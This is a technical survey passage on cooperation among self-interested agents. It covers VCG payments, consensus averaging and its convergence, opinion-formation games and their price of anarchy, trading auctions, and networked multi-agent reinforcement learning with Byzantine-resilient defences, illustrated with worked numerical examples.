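Inducing honest reports can require users to make large payments. When all three users value the payoff equally, a user who earns $u_i$ also pays $u_i$, whichever division the controller picks. Total use is the optimal 6, but each user nets 0, compared with 9 at the Nash equilibrium. The controller could return some of the money, as long as a user's refund does not depend on its own report. In general, though, no scheme can guarantee honest reports and the best total while returning all the money.

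VCG also assumes that agents can make payments and do not collude. In the example with unequal values, the first user would pay less if it bribed the second to report a lower value. VCG is also computationally demanding, because the controller has to solve the problem once for the whole group and once more for each agent, leaving out that agent's payoff. Ten agents therefore require eleven optimisations over the joint actions. If the controller solves these only approximately, as it must in most large Markov games, honest reporting may no longer be each agent's best choice.

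## How agents reach consensus

Consensus protocols are rules that let agents on a network compute some quantities, averages in particular, by exchanging numbers only with their neighbours. A central controller would have to collect every agent's information to compute the same quantities.

### Repeated averaging

In round $t$, each agent $i$ holds a number $x_i(t)$. In the next round it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers:

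$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero unless $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ or $i$ itself. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied this rule as a model of how people with different opinions come to share one. Control theorists later developed it for engineered networks. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004) analyses networks whose links change or delay messages, and relates the speed of agreement to the network's structure.

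Suppose three agents form a line, with a weight of 1/3 on each link. The middle agent gives 1/3 to each of the three numbers. Each end agent gives 1/3 to the middle agent's number and 2/3 to its own. The matrix of weights is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3\\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If three agents start with the values 9, 3 and 0, their values change to (7, 4, 1), then (6, 4, 2), then about (5.33, 4, 2.67), and all approach 4, the average of the starting values.

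This works because each row and column of $W$ adds up to 1, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. The row sums ensure that agents who already agree stay where they are. The column sums keep the total constant, here at 12, so the agents can only settle at the average. The network must also be connected, so that a chain of links joins any two agents. Even then, two agents who each adopt the other's number would swap numbers forever, so agents should keep some weight on their own. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives a simple way to meet these requirements on a connected network with two-way links. Every link gets the same weight, which must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so smaller than 1/2 on the line.

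If the rows add up to 1 but the columns do not, the agents can still agree, though generally on a weighted average. For example, suppose each agent on the line takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours'. The middle agent's starting number then counts for 3/7 of the result and each of the others' for 2/7, so the agents settle at 27/7, or about 3.86.

### How fast the agents agree

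The errors, measured from the average of 4, start at (5, −1, −4), and each round multiplies them by $W$. The eigenvalues of $W$ are 1, 2/3 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to patterns in which all the numbers are equal, and the errors contain none of that because they add up to zero. What remains is a mixture of two patterns:

$$(5,-1,-4) = 4.5\,(1,0,-1) + 0.5\,(1,-2,1).$$

The pattern $(1,-2,1)$ has eigenvalue 0 and disappears in the first round. The pattern $(1,0,-1)$ shrinks to 2/3 of its size every round. The largest error therefore falls from 5 to 3 in the first round, then shrinks at that same rate, to 2 and then 1.33. On any network, the errors eventually shrink at the rate of their slowest pattern, which is the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value.

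If their errors shrink to 2/3 of their previous size each round, the three agents need about 17 rounds to reduce them a thousandfold. Ten agents in a line with the same link weights would need about 210 rounds, because information from one end has to pass through every agent in between. If the three agents could all communicate with one another, setting every weight to 1/3 would give them the exact average in one round.

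The effect of the network is easier to see through its Laplacian, a matrix $L$ with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. If all links have the same weight $\varepsilon$, then $W = I - \varepsilon L$. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, called the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the network is. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that a few random long-distance links can greatly increase it. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, it can be more than 1,500 times as high as when agents communicate only with those nearest them.

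Averaging also requires everyone to take part. If one agent on the line never changes its number, the other two end up at that number. If the two end agents stay at 9 and 0, the middle agent settles at 4.5 and the group never agrees. Olfati-Saber and colleagues define cooperation as consenting to share one's state and follow a common protocol that serves the group, and their analysis assumes that consent.

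### Tracking a changing average

The numbers to be averaged often change while the agents are still averaging them. Starting again after every change works only if the agents can finish before the next one. *Tutorial on Dynamic Average Consensus* (Kia, Van Scoy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which six agents on a one-way ring take a new measurement every two seconds. When the agents restarted at each measurement, they ran out of time before they agreed, but when they kept their earlier estimates and corrected them, they tracked the average closely after a while.

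The basic correction is simple. Each agent adds any change in its own signal $u_i$ to its estimate:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + u_i(t+1) - u_i(t), \qquad x_i(0)=u_i(0).$$

Suppose the three agents have settled at 4 when the first agent's signal rises from 9 to 12, which raises the average to 5. The first agent adds the increase of 3 to its estimate. The estimates become (7, 4, 4), then (6, 5, 4), and approach 5. If the agents had restarted from their signals, (12, 3, 0), the largest initial error would have been 7 instead of 2.

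If the signals keep changing, the estimates may lag behind permanently. For example, if the first signal rises by 3 every round while the other two stay constant, the average rises by 1 per round, and in the long run the first agent's estimate is 5 too high while the others' are 1 and 4 too low. If all three signals rise by 3, there is no lag, because each agent observes the common change in its own signal. Kia and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous time. Their bound on the error depends on how fast the signals change relative to one another, divided by the connectivity of the network.

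The method relies on the estimates having the same total as the signals. If one of three agents starts with an estimate that is 3 too high, all three estimates end up permanently 1 too high. An agent that leaves the group can cause a similar permanent error, since the remaining estimates may not have the same total as the remaining signals.

The alternative is flooding, in which every agent forwards every signal until all agents have all the signals. This suits small networks, but in large ones it takes a lot of communication and memory, and it exposes each agent's signal to the entire group.

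### What the agents agree on

Whether consensus helps the three resource users depends on what they average. If they treat the numbers 9, 3 and 0 as their actual draws and average those, they agree on 4 each, use up all 12 units and earn nothing. Averaging equalizes their draws without changing the total, so it cannot bring total use down to the optimal 6 or the equilibrium 9.

| What agents agree on | Example | What they do as a result |
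|---|---|---|
| Their states or actions | Vehicles match their speeds | They all do the same thing |
| Value estimates | Users agree on the average payoff from a set of draws | Each follows its own policy |
| Policies | Users agree that one draws 4 and the others 1 each | Each carries out its part, which may differ |
| Estimates of one another's actions | Users agree on how much each of them is drawing | Each chooses its own reply |

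Agents that agree on states or actions behave alike by definition, but other kinds of agreement do not guarantee this. For example, agents with identical policies can act differently if they observe different things. Agreement on value estimates helps agents learn a common objective, and agreement on estimates of actions helps them find a Nash equilibrium.

In many applications, agents agree on one quantity but differ in another. In an example from Kia and colleagues, robots follow a group of moving targets, and each robot can see only one target. The robots use dynamic consensus to agree on the centre of the group, then take up different positions around it, because they would collide if they agreed on their own positions instead.

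### Agreement as an equilibrium

The simplest reason for a self-interested agent to move towards its neighbours is that its payoff falls as it gets further from them. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (2009), by Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma, formulates consensus in this way. Each agent's payoff is minus the sum of its distances from its neighbours, and the potential function is minus the total distance over all links. When one agent moves, only the lengths of its own links change, so its payoff and the potential change by the same amount. Every agent gets the highest possible payoff when they all agree.

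The agents' interests do not conflict in this game, but it can have equilibria without agreement. One example is four agents in a line at 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second agent's distances from its neighbours add up to 1 wherever it stands between them, so it gains nothing by moving, and the same holds for the third. If the distances are squared, the second agent prefers 1/2, and the only equilibria on a connected network are those in which all agents agree.

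Agents may also have views of their own. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give each agent a fixed target $s_i$ and a cost for leaving it:

$$c_i = (x_i-s_i)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

Here the weights say how much the agent cares about each neighbour, and they need not add up to 1. The best reply is again an average, with the agent's target included:

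$$x_i = \frac{s_i+\sum_j w_{ij}x_j}{1+\sum_j w_{ij}}.$$

Agents who repeat this step converge to the game's only Nash equilibrium, but generally not to a consensus. With two agents, a weight of 1 and targets of 0 and 1, the equilibrium conditions are $x_1 = x_2/2$ and $x_2=(1+x_1)/2$, which give (1/3, 2/3). Each agent's cost is 1/9 for leaving its target plus 1/9 for disagreeing, so the total cost is 4/9, or about 0.44. The lowest possible total is 0.4, at (0.4, 0.6). The agents compromise too little because each ignores how moving closer would reduce the other's cost.

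### How much the agents lose

The loss in this example is a factor of 10/9. Bindel and colleagues prove that the factor never exceeds 9/8 on an undirected network, where neighbours care about each other equally, regardless of the number of agents or their targets. In the resource game, by contrast, the users' combined earnings fall further below the optimum as the number of users grows.

The undirected game is also a potential game. Its equilibrium minimises

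$$\sum_i (x_i-s_i)^2+\sum_{\text{links}}w_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

which counts the disagreement on each link once. The total cost counts it twice, because both agents pay. Since the two functions differ by at most a factor of 2, the equilibrium can cost at most twice the optimum.

To get the sharper bound, Bindel and colleagues break the targets down into eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian, with links counted according to their weights. If the targets follow a single eigenvector with eigenvalue $\ell$, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is

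$$\frac{(\ell+2)(2\ell+1)}{2(\ell+1)^2}.$$

For the two agents, $\ell=2$ and the ratio is 10/9. The ratio peaks at 9/8 when $\ell=1$. For any other targets, it is a weighted average of its values at different $\ell$, so it cannot exceed 9/8. The ratio approaches 1 when agents care very little about their neighbours, or so much that they nearly agree.

Three agents in a line with unit weights and targets of 0, 1/2 and 1 reach the maximum ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost, which is 9/8. In equilibrium they choose 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, at a total cost of 3/8. The optimal choices are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, at a total cost of 1/3. The middle agent has no reason to move, so the improvement comes from the two end agents moving closer to it.

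The bound fails if influence runs in only one direction. Suppose 100 followers with a target of 0 all want to be close to a leader with a target of 1, and the leader ignores them. In equilibrium the leader stays at 1 and each follower chooses 1/2 at a cost of 1/2, for a total cost of 50. If the leader moved to 0, the followers would too, and the total would be 1. If the leader takes even one follower into account, the equilibrium shifts to 2/3 for the leader and 1/3 for the followers, and the total cost falls to about 22.

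Bindel and colleagues also bound the loss for unweighted directed networks in which each agent influences as many others as influence it. The loss in these networks is at most one more than the largest number of neighbours any agent has. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class of Directed Graphs* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2016) extends such guarantees to a wider class of directed networks and gives an example just outside its conditions where the loss has no limit.

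### Moving targets

Agents with fixed targets stay apart, but they can reach full agreement if their targets move with them. In *Game-based coordination control of multi-agent systems* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), agents play a new game in every round. Each agent is penalised for moving away from its current position, rather than from a permanent target, and for differing from its neighbours' next positions. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

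With equal weight on the two costs, agents at 0 and 1 first move to 1/3 and 2/3, as before. But these positions become their new reference points, so the agents next move to 4/9 and 5/9, and the gap keeps shrinking by a factor of 3 at each step. Zhou and colleagues prove that the agents reach consensus from every starting position if and only if the network has a directed spanning tree, meaning that information from at least one agent can reach all the others.

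This game is harder for the agents than ordinary averaging because they move simultaneously to an equilibrium, and each agent's equilibrium position generally depends on the current positions of agents well beyond its neighbours. If each agent responds to its neighbours' current positions instead of their next ones, the rule reduces to the averaging protocol.

### Choosing objectives that lead to consensus

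These games start with the agents' costs and derive their behaviour, but a designer may want to do the reverse. Bauso, Giarré and Pesenti (2008), in *Noncooperative Dynamic Games for Inventory Applications*, summarise their earlier work on this problem. In that work, a supervisor chooses each agent's objective so that every rational agent has a single best protocol, and together these protocols bring the group to the value the supervisor wants. This form of mechanism design requires a supervisor who can set the agents' objectives.

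Their 2008 paper takes the objectives as given and uses consensus to reach a good equilibrium. Retailers decide whether to order stock, and the cost per retailer falls as more order. Suppose a delivery costs 12, shared equally among those who order, and is worth 7 to each of the first two retailers but only 3 to the third. If all three order, each pays 4 and the third loses 1. If only the first two order, each pays 6 and gains 1. Nobody ordering is also an equilibrium, since a retailer who ordered alone would pay the full 12.

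To avoid the worse equilibrium, the retailers use averaging to estimate how many of them are ordering. They begin by assuming that everyone is. Once their estimates settle, any retailer for whom the number is too low drops out and lowers its estimate, and the others learn of the change through further averaging. In the example, the third retailer drops out and all three retailers' estimates settle at 2, which is enough for the first two to keep ordering.

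Bauso and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the best equilibrium for the players, provided no player who orders is exactly indifferent. This equilibrium need not be the joint optimum. Here the two retailers gain 2 between them, while a delivery shared by all three would be worth 17 and cost 12, a gain of 5. The third retailer would need compensation to take part.

*A Game Theory Approach to Multi-Agent Team Cooperation* (Semsar-Kazerooni and Khorasani, 2009) presents a method that aims for a joint optimum from the start. Each agent, which could be a vehicle matching its speed to others, has a cost that depends on its disagreement with neighbours and its control effort. The designer first calculates each agent's cost when all agents minimise their own costs. The designer then combines the individual costs into a weighted team cost and chooses the weights using the Nash bargaining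 solution, with the non-cooperative costs as the outcome if the agents reach no agreement. An agent that gains more from cooperating gets a lower weight.

Minimising the team cost normally requires every agent to know the state of the whole team. Semsar-Kazerooni and Khorasani therefore add constraints that limit each agent's controller to information from its neighbours. Each agent can then run its own controller locally, but whoever designs the controllers must still know all the costs.

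*Robust consensus-seeking via a multi-player nonzero-sum differential game* (Mylvaganam and Piet-Lahanier, 2020) keeps the agents' cost functions separate and adds a player that represents outside disturbances. The agents' equilibrium strategies balance agreement, effort and protection against the worst disturbance. However, these strategies use the state of the entire system, and the paper leaves the design of a distributed version to later work.

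### A trading auction

Agents may have to choose one plan from a list when their preferences conflict. They can't average the options if these are, say, the orders in which aircraft could land. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction in which self-interested agents pay one another to accept a plan. Each agent privately knows what every option would cost it and how much it values a unit of a tradable asset, such as carbon credits.

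The agents take turns naming the option they currently like best. Naming an option commits an agent to pay a fixed number of units to each of the others if that option wins. This makes the option less attractive to the agent that named it and more attractive to everyone else. In an example with two agents, option A would cost the first agent 10 and the second 7, while option B would cost them 4 and 9. The first agent values a unit at 0.8 and the second at 1.2. Each time an agent names an option, it promises the other agent one more unit if that option wins.

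| Turn | Who chooses | First agent's payoff from A and B | Second agent's payoff from A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | −10, −4 | −7, −9 | B |
| 2 | Second | −10, −4.8 | −7, −7.8 | A |
| 3 | First | −9.2, −4.8 | −8.2, −7.8 | B |
| 4 | Second | −9.2, −5.6 | −8.2, −6.6 | B |
| 5 | First | −9.2, −4.8 | −8.2, −7.8 | B |

By turn 5 the payoffs are the same as at turn 3, with the same agent to move, and both agents now prefer B. The auction ends with B, which has the lower total cost (13 against 17). Under the offers at that point, the first agent pays one unit to the second. In longer auctions, a repeated position may involve several options. The promised payments then shrink and the bidding continues until every agent is nearly indifferent among the remaining options.

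Im and colleagues prove that the auction always ends, but their upper limit on its length is very loose. For four agents and 24 options, it exceeds $10^{180}$ steps. In 1,000 simulations of that size, in which four aircraft chose an order of arrival, the auction took a median of 53 steps and at most 380. At one message per second, that is under a minute in the typical case and a little over six minutes in the slowest. The median outcome had the lowest possible total cost, and the worst was 20.3% above it. Stopping after five steps and taking the most popular option raised the median total cost to 182.7% above the lowest possible.

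"Without direct communication" here means that the agents send no private messages to one another. They still broadcast every choice, and everyone can see the resulting offers. In the aircraft example, a central coordinator also draws up the list of safe options beforehand.

The agents' self-interest is also limited, because each picks the best option at the current offers without considering how its choice will affect later ones. The results therefore don't show what would happen if agents bid strategically. The order of turns can also change the outcome. In the two-agent example, the second agent ends with −7.8 but would have had −7 under option A with no payments, so it might prefer not to take part if it expected A to be chosen anyway. The auction also needs some way to make agents carry out the chosen plan and pay what they promised. By Harsanyi's test, this enforcement makes the final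 agreement binding, even though the agents reach it by following their own interests.

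## Learning a common objective over a communication network

Learning algorithms can use repeated averaging when each agent sees only its own reward $r^i$ but the designer wants all agents to maximise the team-average reward,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r^i.$$

Agents exchange messages only with their neighbours, and no controller collects their rewards. Suppose the three resource users form a line and draw 3, 2 and 1. They earn 18, 12 and 6, but each knows only its own reward, so none can tell that the average is 12 or that this is the highest average possible.

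### QD-learning

Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, extended Q-learning to this problem. In their model, a remote controller such as a building's thermostat chooses the actions. The agents, which could be temperature sensors, observe the state, the action and their own costs. Each agent keeps a table of estimates and updates the entry for the state and action that have just occurred. For rewards instead of costs, the update is

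$$\hat Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow \hat Q^i(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r^i + \gamma \max_b \hat Q^i(s',b) - \hat Q^i(s,a)\Bigr) + \beta \sum_{j}\bigl(\hat Q^j(s,a) - \hat Q^i(s,a)\bigr),$$

where the last sum runs over agent $i$'s neighbours. The term with $\alpha$ is the usual Q-learning correction, based on the agent's own reward. The term with $\beta$ pulls the estimate towards those of the neighbours.

If the three users keep drawing 3, 2 and 1 and only the present round counts, their estimates without messages would approach 18, 12 and 6. With messages and $\alpha=\beta$, they settle at 15, 12 and 9. At 15, the first user's reward pulls its estimate up by $3\alpha$ and its neighbour's estimate pulls it down by $3\beta$, so the two cancel. If $\beta$ is five times $\alpha$, the estimates settle at 13, 12 and 11. In general, the first and third users remain $6/(1+\beta/\alpha)$ away from the true average,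 so all three agree on 12 only if $\beta/\alpha$ grows without limit. Kar and colleagues therefore shrink both step sizes over time, but $\alpha$ faster than $\beta$.

Adding all the agents' updates shows why this leads to the right values. The pulls between neighbours cancel in pairs, so the average Q-table changes only through the Q-learning terms. Once the agents agree, the average follows ordinary Q-learning with the team-average reward. Until then, their targets can be too high. For example, if one agent values two actions at 10 and 0 and another values them at 0 and 10, each agent's highest estimate is 10, but the average estimate for each action is 5.

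Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's table converges to the correct values for the team average with probability 1, provided each state and action recurs indefinitely. Links may fail at random, and the network has to be connected only on average, even if it is never connected at any one moment.

The method does not let agents choose their own actions or cope with a state they cannot fully observe. It also needs a value for each joint action, so each of the three users would store a table as large as a central controller's.

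### The networked actor-critic

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, let each agent choose its own actions and replaced the table with a critic that has far fewer parameters. Their agents maximise the long-run average of $\bar r$ without discounting. The critic $Q(s,a;\omega^i)$ estimates by how much the team's rewards will exceed that long-run average after joint action $a$ in state $s$. In each round, agent $i$ does the following:

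1. It receives its reward $r^i$ and observes the next state $s'$ and everyone's next actions $a'$.
2. It computes its temporal-difference error, which is the gap between its old estimate and the new evidence:
$$\delta^i = r^i - \mu^i + Q(s',a';\omega^i) - Q(s,a;\omega^i),$$
where $\mu^i$ is a running average of its own rewards.
3. It adjusts its critic to reduce this error, $\tilde\omega^i = \omega^i + \beta_\omega\,\delta^i\,\nabla_\omega Q(s,a;\omega^i)$.
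4. It adjusts its policy parameters $\theta^i$ to make its action more likely if the critic rates the action above the policy's average, with the others' actions held fixed. COMA makes the same comparison with a central critic.
5. It sends $\tilde\omega^i$ to its neighbours and replaces its own critic with a weighted average, $\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde\omega^j$.

Other agents' rewards influence the agent only through step 5. In the resource game, the first user's payoff is $12x_1 - x_1^2 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$. A critic that can represent any user's payoff needs nine coefficients, one for each draw, each square and each product of two draws. Averaging the three users' coefficients gives 4 for each draw, $-1/3$ for each square and $-2/3$ for each product. These are the coefficients of the average payoff $X(12-X)/3$.

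If each policy is a single draw, the averaged critic leads the users to a total use of 6, as a central critic for the total payoff would. Without step 5, each critic would estimate only its own user's payoff, and the users would reach the Nash equilibrium.

A second version of the algorithm uses a state-value critic, so agents no longer need to see the next joint action before updating. However, they must also learn and average a model of $\bar r$, because an agent's own temporal-difference error reflects only its own reward.

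### Assumptions and guarantees

The convergence proofs for the networked actor-critic make these assumptions:

- All agents observe the full state and the joint action.
- Rewards are bounded, every policy gives each action a positive probability, and the agents can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, none of which is redundant.
- The step sizes shrink at suitable rates, and the policy's shrink faster than the critic's, so that the critic learns about a nearly constant policy.
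- The weights an agent gives to the messages it uses add up to 1, and the weights that others and the agent itself give to its message add up to 1 on average. The network is also connected on average.

Agents can choose suitable weights locally. With Metropolis weights, each link gets 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger number of neighbours that either of its two agents has. On the line of three users, each link gets 1/3, as in the earlier averaging example.

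Other weights can change the objective. If each user on the line took a plain average of its own critic and its neighbours', the middle user's payoff would count for more than the others'. The users would still agree, but on an objective that would be highest when the middle user drew all 6 units.

Under these assumptions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that for fixed policies, each agent's critic converges to the one a central learner with access to all the rewards would find. The policies converge to a point where the estimated gradient is zero, which is close to a local optimum if the critic is accurate. The proofs give no rate of convergence and do not cover neural networks, for which temporal-difference learning can diverge even with a single agent.

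Agents send neither their rewards nor their policy parameters, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the method as preserving privacy in this sense. Neighbours may still be able to infer much about both. If all agents are connected and use equal weights, they start each round with identical critics. A neighbour can then subtract the shared critic from agent $i$'s message, recover $\delta^i$, and work out $r^i - \mu^i$. Policies are also exposed, because every agent sees the states and actions and can count how often another agent takes each action.

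### Stuck at a worse optimum

A correct shared critic does not ensure that agents find the best joint policy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example in which two agents share a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If they choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

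$$2pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

When both agents choose A with probability below 1/3, each does better by choosing B more often, so gradient learning ends at a reward of 1. A central controller would not get stuck there, because it could shift probability directly from (B, B) to (A, A). Better communication about rewards would not help the agents, because each would still change only its own policy.

A second example shows a problem caused by hidden states. An agent goes left with probability $p$ without seeing whether the state is L, M or R. Going left in L or right in R leaves the state unchanged, and the opposite choice leads to M. From M, left leads to L and right to R. The team earns 1 in L or R and nothing in M. At $p=1/2$ the gradient is zero and the average reward is 2/3, but $p=1/4$ would give 10/13, or about 0.77. A zero gradient therefore does not guarantee that even one agent's policy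 is the best available to it. The example is weaker evidence about where learning ends, because $p=1/2$ is the worst policy available and any small disturbance would move a learner away from it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues remove such traps by adding a bonus for random behaviour. If the bonus is large enough, the objective has a single peak, and under further conditions the learners approach it up to the remaining estimation errors. But this peak is no longer the best policy for the original reward. In the A-or-B example, the bonus (the entropy of each policy) removes the second peak once its weight exceeds about 0.32, and the agents still earn about 1.99 instead of 2. The proof requires the objective to curve downwards everywhere, a stronger condition that holds only for weights above 3/4. Near that weight, the agents choose A about 91% of the time and earn about 1.66.

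### Messages limited to a neighbourhood

In large networks, agents may be unable to observe the states and actions of all the others. Zhang, Shi and colleagues analyse an algorithm that uses only data from within $k$ links, or hops, of each agent. Each agent learns a critic for its own reward, based on the states and actions in that neighbourhood. To update its policy, it adds up the estimates of all critics within $k$ hops, so the agents do no repeated averaging.

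The method relies on agents having less influence on one another the further apart they are. If this influence shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ with each hop, ignoring agents more than $k$ hops away causes an error proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. The finite-sample bound on the squared gradient contains the square of this error, a term for the critic's limited features, and a learning term. When the step sizes decrease, the learning term shrinks more slowly than $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps, so halving it takes more than 16 times as many steps.

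The numerical test used 8 to 64 maintenance units on paths and 9 to 64 on square grids. Each unit is healthy or unhealthy, decides whether to pay for an intervention, and is affected by its neighbours' health and previous actions. Information from a larger neighbourhood made the results worse unless the critic had enough features to represent it. After 3,000 training steps on paths, critics with 16 features gave a reward of 0.676 per agent with neighbourhood size $k=1$ but only 0.392 with $k=3$. With 32 features, $k=3$ did as well as $k=1$. On grids, it took 64 features for every $k$ from 1 to 3 to reach about 0.676. Critics that stored a full table reached at most 0.369 on paths and about 0.058 on grids.

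The method needs each user's influence to fade with distance, but in the resource game every draw affects every user directly. Suppose the users on the line count only payoffs within one hop. The middle user then maximises the total payoff, while each end user ignores the other's payoff. If they start from equal draws and each follows the slope of the payoffs it counts, the end users finish drawing 4 each and the middle user draws nothing. The total payoff is then 32 instead of 36.

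Shibl and Gupta (2024), in *A Scalable Game Theoretic Approach for Coordination of Multiple Dynamic Systems*, also limit information to nearby agents, but their agents follow their own payoffs in a Markov potential game. The aim is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, which serves a common goal only if a designer chooses the payoffs accordingly. Their bound on what an agent could gain by deviating is

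$$\varepsilon = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of hops and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. They tested the method on 30 agents balancing 60 jobs and on 20 sensors, linked in a ring, that moved around a 5-by-5 grid. In both tests the error fell as $\kappa$ grew.

The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can have a value above 10, yet the bound is still about 3.1 at ten hops, which is enough to reach every sensor on the ring of 20. The supporting lemmas also use value estimates based on $\kappa^2$ hops, so three hops in the formula correspond to nine in the proof.

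### Sending rewards instead of critics

Agents can also send smaller messages by averaging rewards instead of critic parameters. *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025) does this, so each message is a single number. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the critic needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ steps to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, or $1/\epsilon^2$ counting the averaging rounds within each step. This total is of the same order as in earlier methods that exchange whole critics.

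How much communication the users save by sending rewards instead of critic parameters depends on the size of the critic. If the three users draw 3, 2 and 1 and average their payoffs on the line, the largest error falls from 6 to about 0.1 after ten rounds. Each user has then sent each neighbour ten numbers, compared with nine for a single exchange of the critic above. If the critic were a neural network with thousands of parameters, sending rewards would require far less communication. However, it reduces privacy, because neighbours see one another's actual rewards in the first round.

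### Networked MADDPG and shared advice

*Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025) applied critic averaging to neural networks. Each agent trains on its own observations, its own rewards and everyone's actions, and learns a model of what the other agents would do. In the "hard" version, agents replace their critics with a weighted average after each learning step. In the "soft" version, they keep their own critics but are penalised for differing from their neighbours'.

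In the main test, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 agents had to spread out to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Standard MADDPG, with its central critics, reached the best final scores with two and three agents. With four and five, all methods reached about the same score, and the decentralised ones got there faster. With ten, both MADDPG and hard averaging were unstable. Raising the total weight on other agents' critics from 0.001 to 0.05 made hard averaging unstable with three agents and stopped it from converging with more than three.

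Neither networked version beat the decentralised version without messages. This result provides little evidence about the value of averaging when rewards are private, because all agents in the landmark task receive the same reward, so none lacks information about the others' rewards. The task was also hard for every method, and agents learned effective policies only in groups of two or three. In a separate task with an adversary, Bolliger and colleagues found no effective policies.

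In *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), "consensus" means that agents summarise the overall situation similarly, rather than that they average their parameters. The agents train a neural network to produce these summaries from their different local observations. An agent broadcasts its observation and how certain it is about what to do. Others reply with advice if they have seen that observation before, are at least as certain, and have a value estimate within the agent's own range. The agent gives more weight to advisers whose summaries resemble its own. If it draws one of the actions they rate lowest, it draws again. It also adds their rating of its action to its reward.

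Zu and colleagues added this procedure to independent Q-learning and tested it on StarCraft battles and simulated football, with five random seeds per task. The combined method's learning curves rose faster and ended higher than those of independent Q-learning alone and three other methods. Removing any of its four main components lowered the win rate on one StarCraft map. The method has no convergence guarantee. Its agents also broadcast their observations to the whole group, so it loses much of the privacy and reduced communication of the networked actor-critic.

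### When a user follows its own payoff

With the networked actor-critic, three users who start from equal draws learn to draw 2 each. One user could then raise its payoff from 12 to 16 by drawing 4. If the others keep learning, that user can gain much more.

Suppose one user still sends honest critic updates but follows the slope of its own payoff. It draws more, which pushes total use above 6. The other two see the team average fall and draw less. This continues until the first user draws all 6 units and the others draw nothing. The table gives the outcome for each number of users who switch to their own payoffs.

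| Users following their own payoff | Draws | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| One | 6, 0, 0 | 36, 0, 0 | 36 |
| Two | 4, 4, 0 | 16, 16, 0 | 32 |
| Three | 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |

A user earns more by following its own payoff whatever the others do: 36 instead of 12 if neither of the others does so, 16 instead of 0 if one does, and 9 instead of 0 if both do. Yet all three earn more when nobody does this than when everyone does, so the choice of objective is itself a prisoner's dilemma. With a single defector, the team average stays at its maximum of 12, so a designer who monitored only that average would not detect the defection.

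The messages give users the information they need to pursue the team average, but the incentive to do so would have to come from a contract or the threat of punishment in later rounds.

### Faulty and dishonest agents

An agent can also disrupt learning through its messages. As in simple averaging, a faulty agent that never updates its critic can pull the other agents' critics towards its own. A dishonest agent can benefit itself with a much smaller distortion, and each of its messages looks ordinary. For example, if one resource user multiplies its reward by 1.01 before each update, the agreed objective gives that user's payoff slightly more weight and is then highest when that user draws all 6 units.

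Byzantine agents may deviate from the protocol in any way. A common defence is the trimmed mean, which *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes as discarding the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest values received for each parameter. Suppose four honest agents hold 6, 10, 12 and 14, with an average of 10.5, and a fifth sends a false number. That number could shift a plain average to any value. Trimming one value at each end gives an average of 12 if the false number is very high and about 9.3 if it is very low. Trimming therefore limits the attacker's influence but does not remove it. Methods that remove it entirely quickly become computationally impractical as the number of parameters grows.

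Trimming can also discard honest information, which is a serious drawback when rewards differ between agents. If the three resource users trimmed the highest and lowest of their payoffs, only the median would remain. The median is 12 when each user draws 2, but 18 when two users draw 3 each and the third draws nothing, so the group would learn to prefer leaving one user out even if all three were honest.

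Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify further limits. When agents trim values separately, one agent may accept a neighbour's value while the neighbour rejects that agent's value, and the weights are then no longer doubly stochastic. Existing methods guarantee only that agents end up near the result they would have reached without an attack, and how near is generally hard to determine. Many also require a form of network connectivity that is computationally hard to check.

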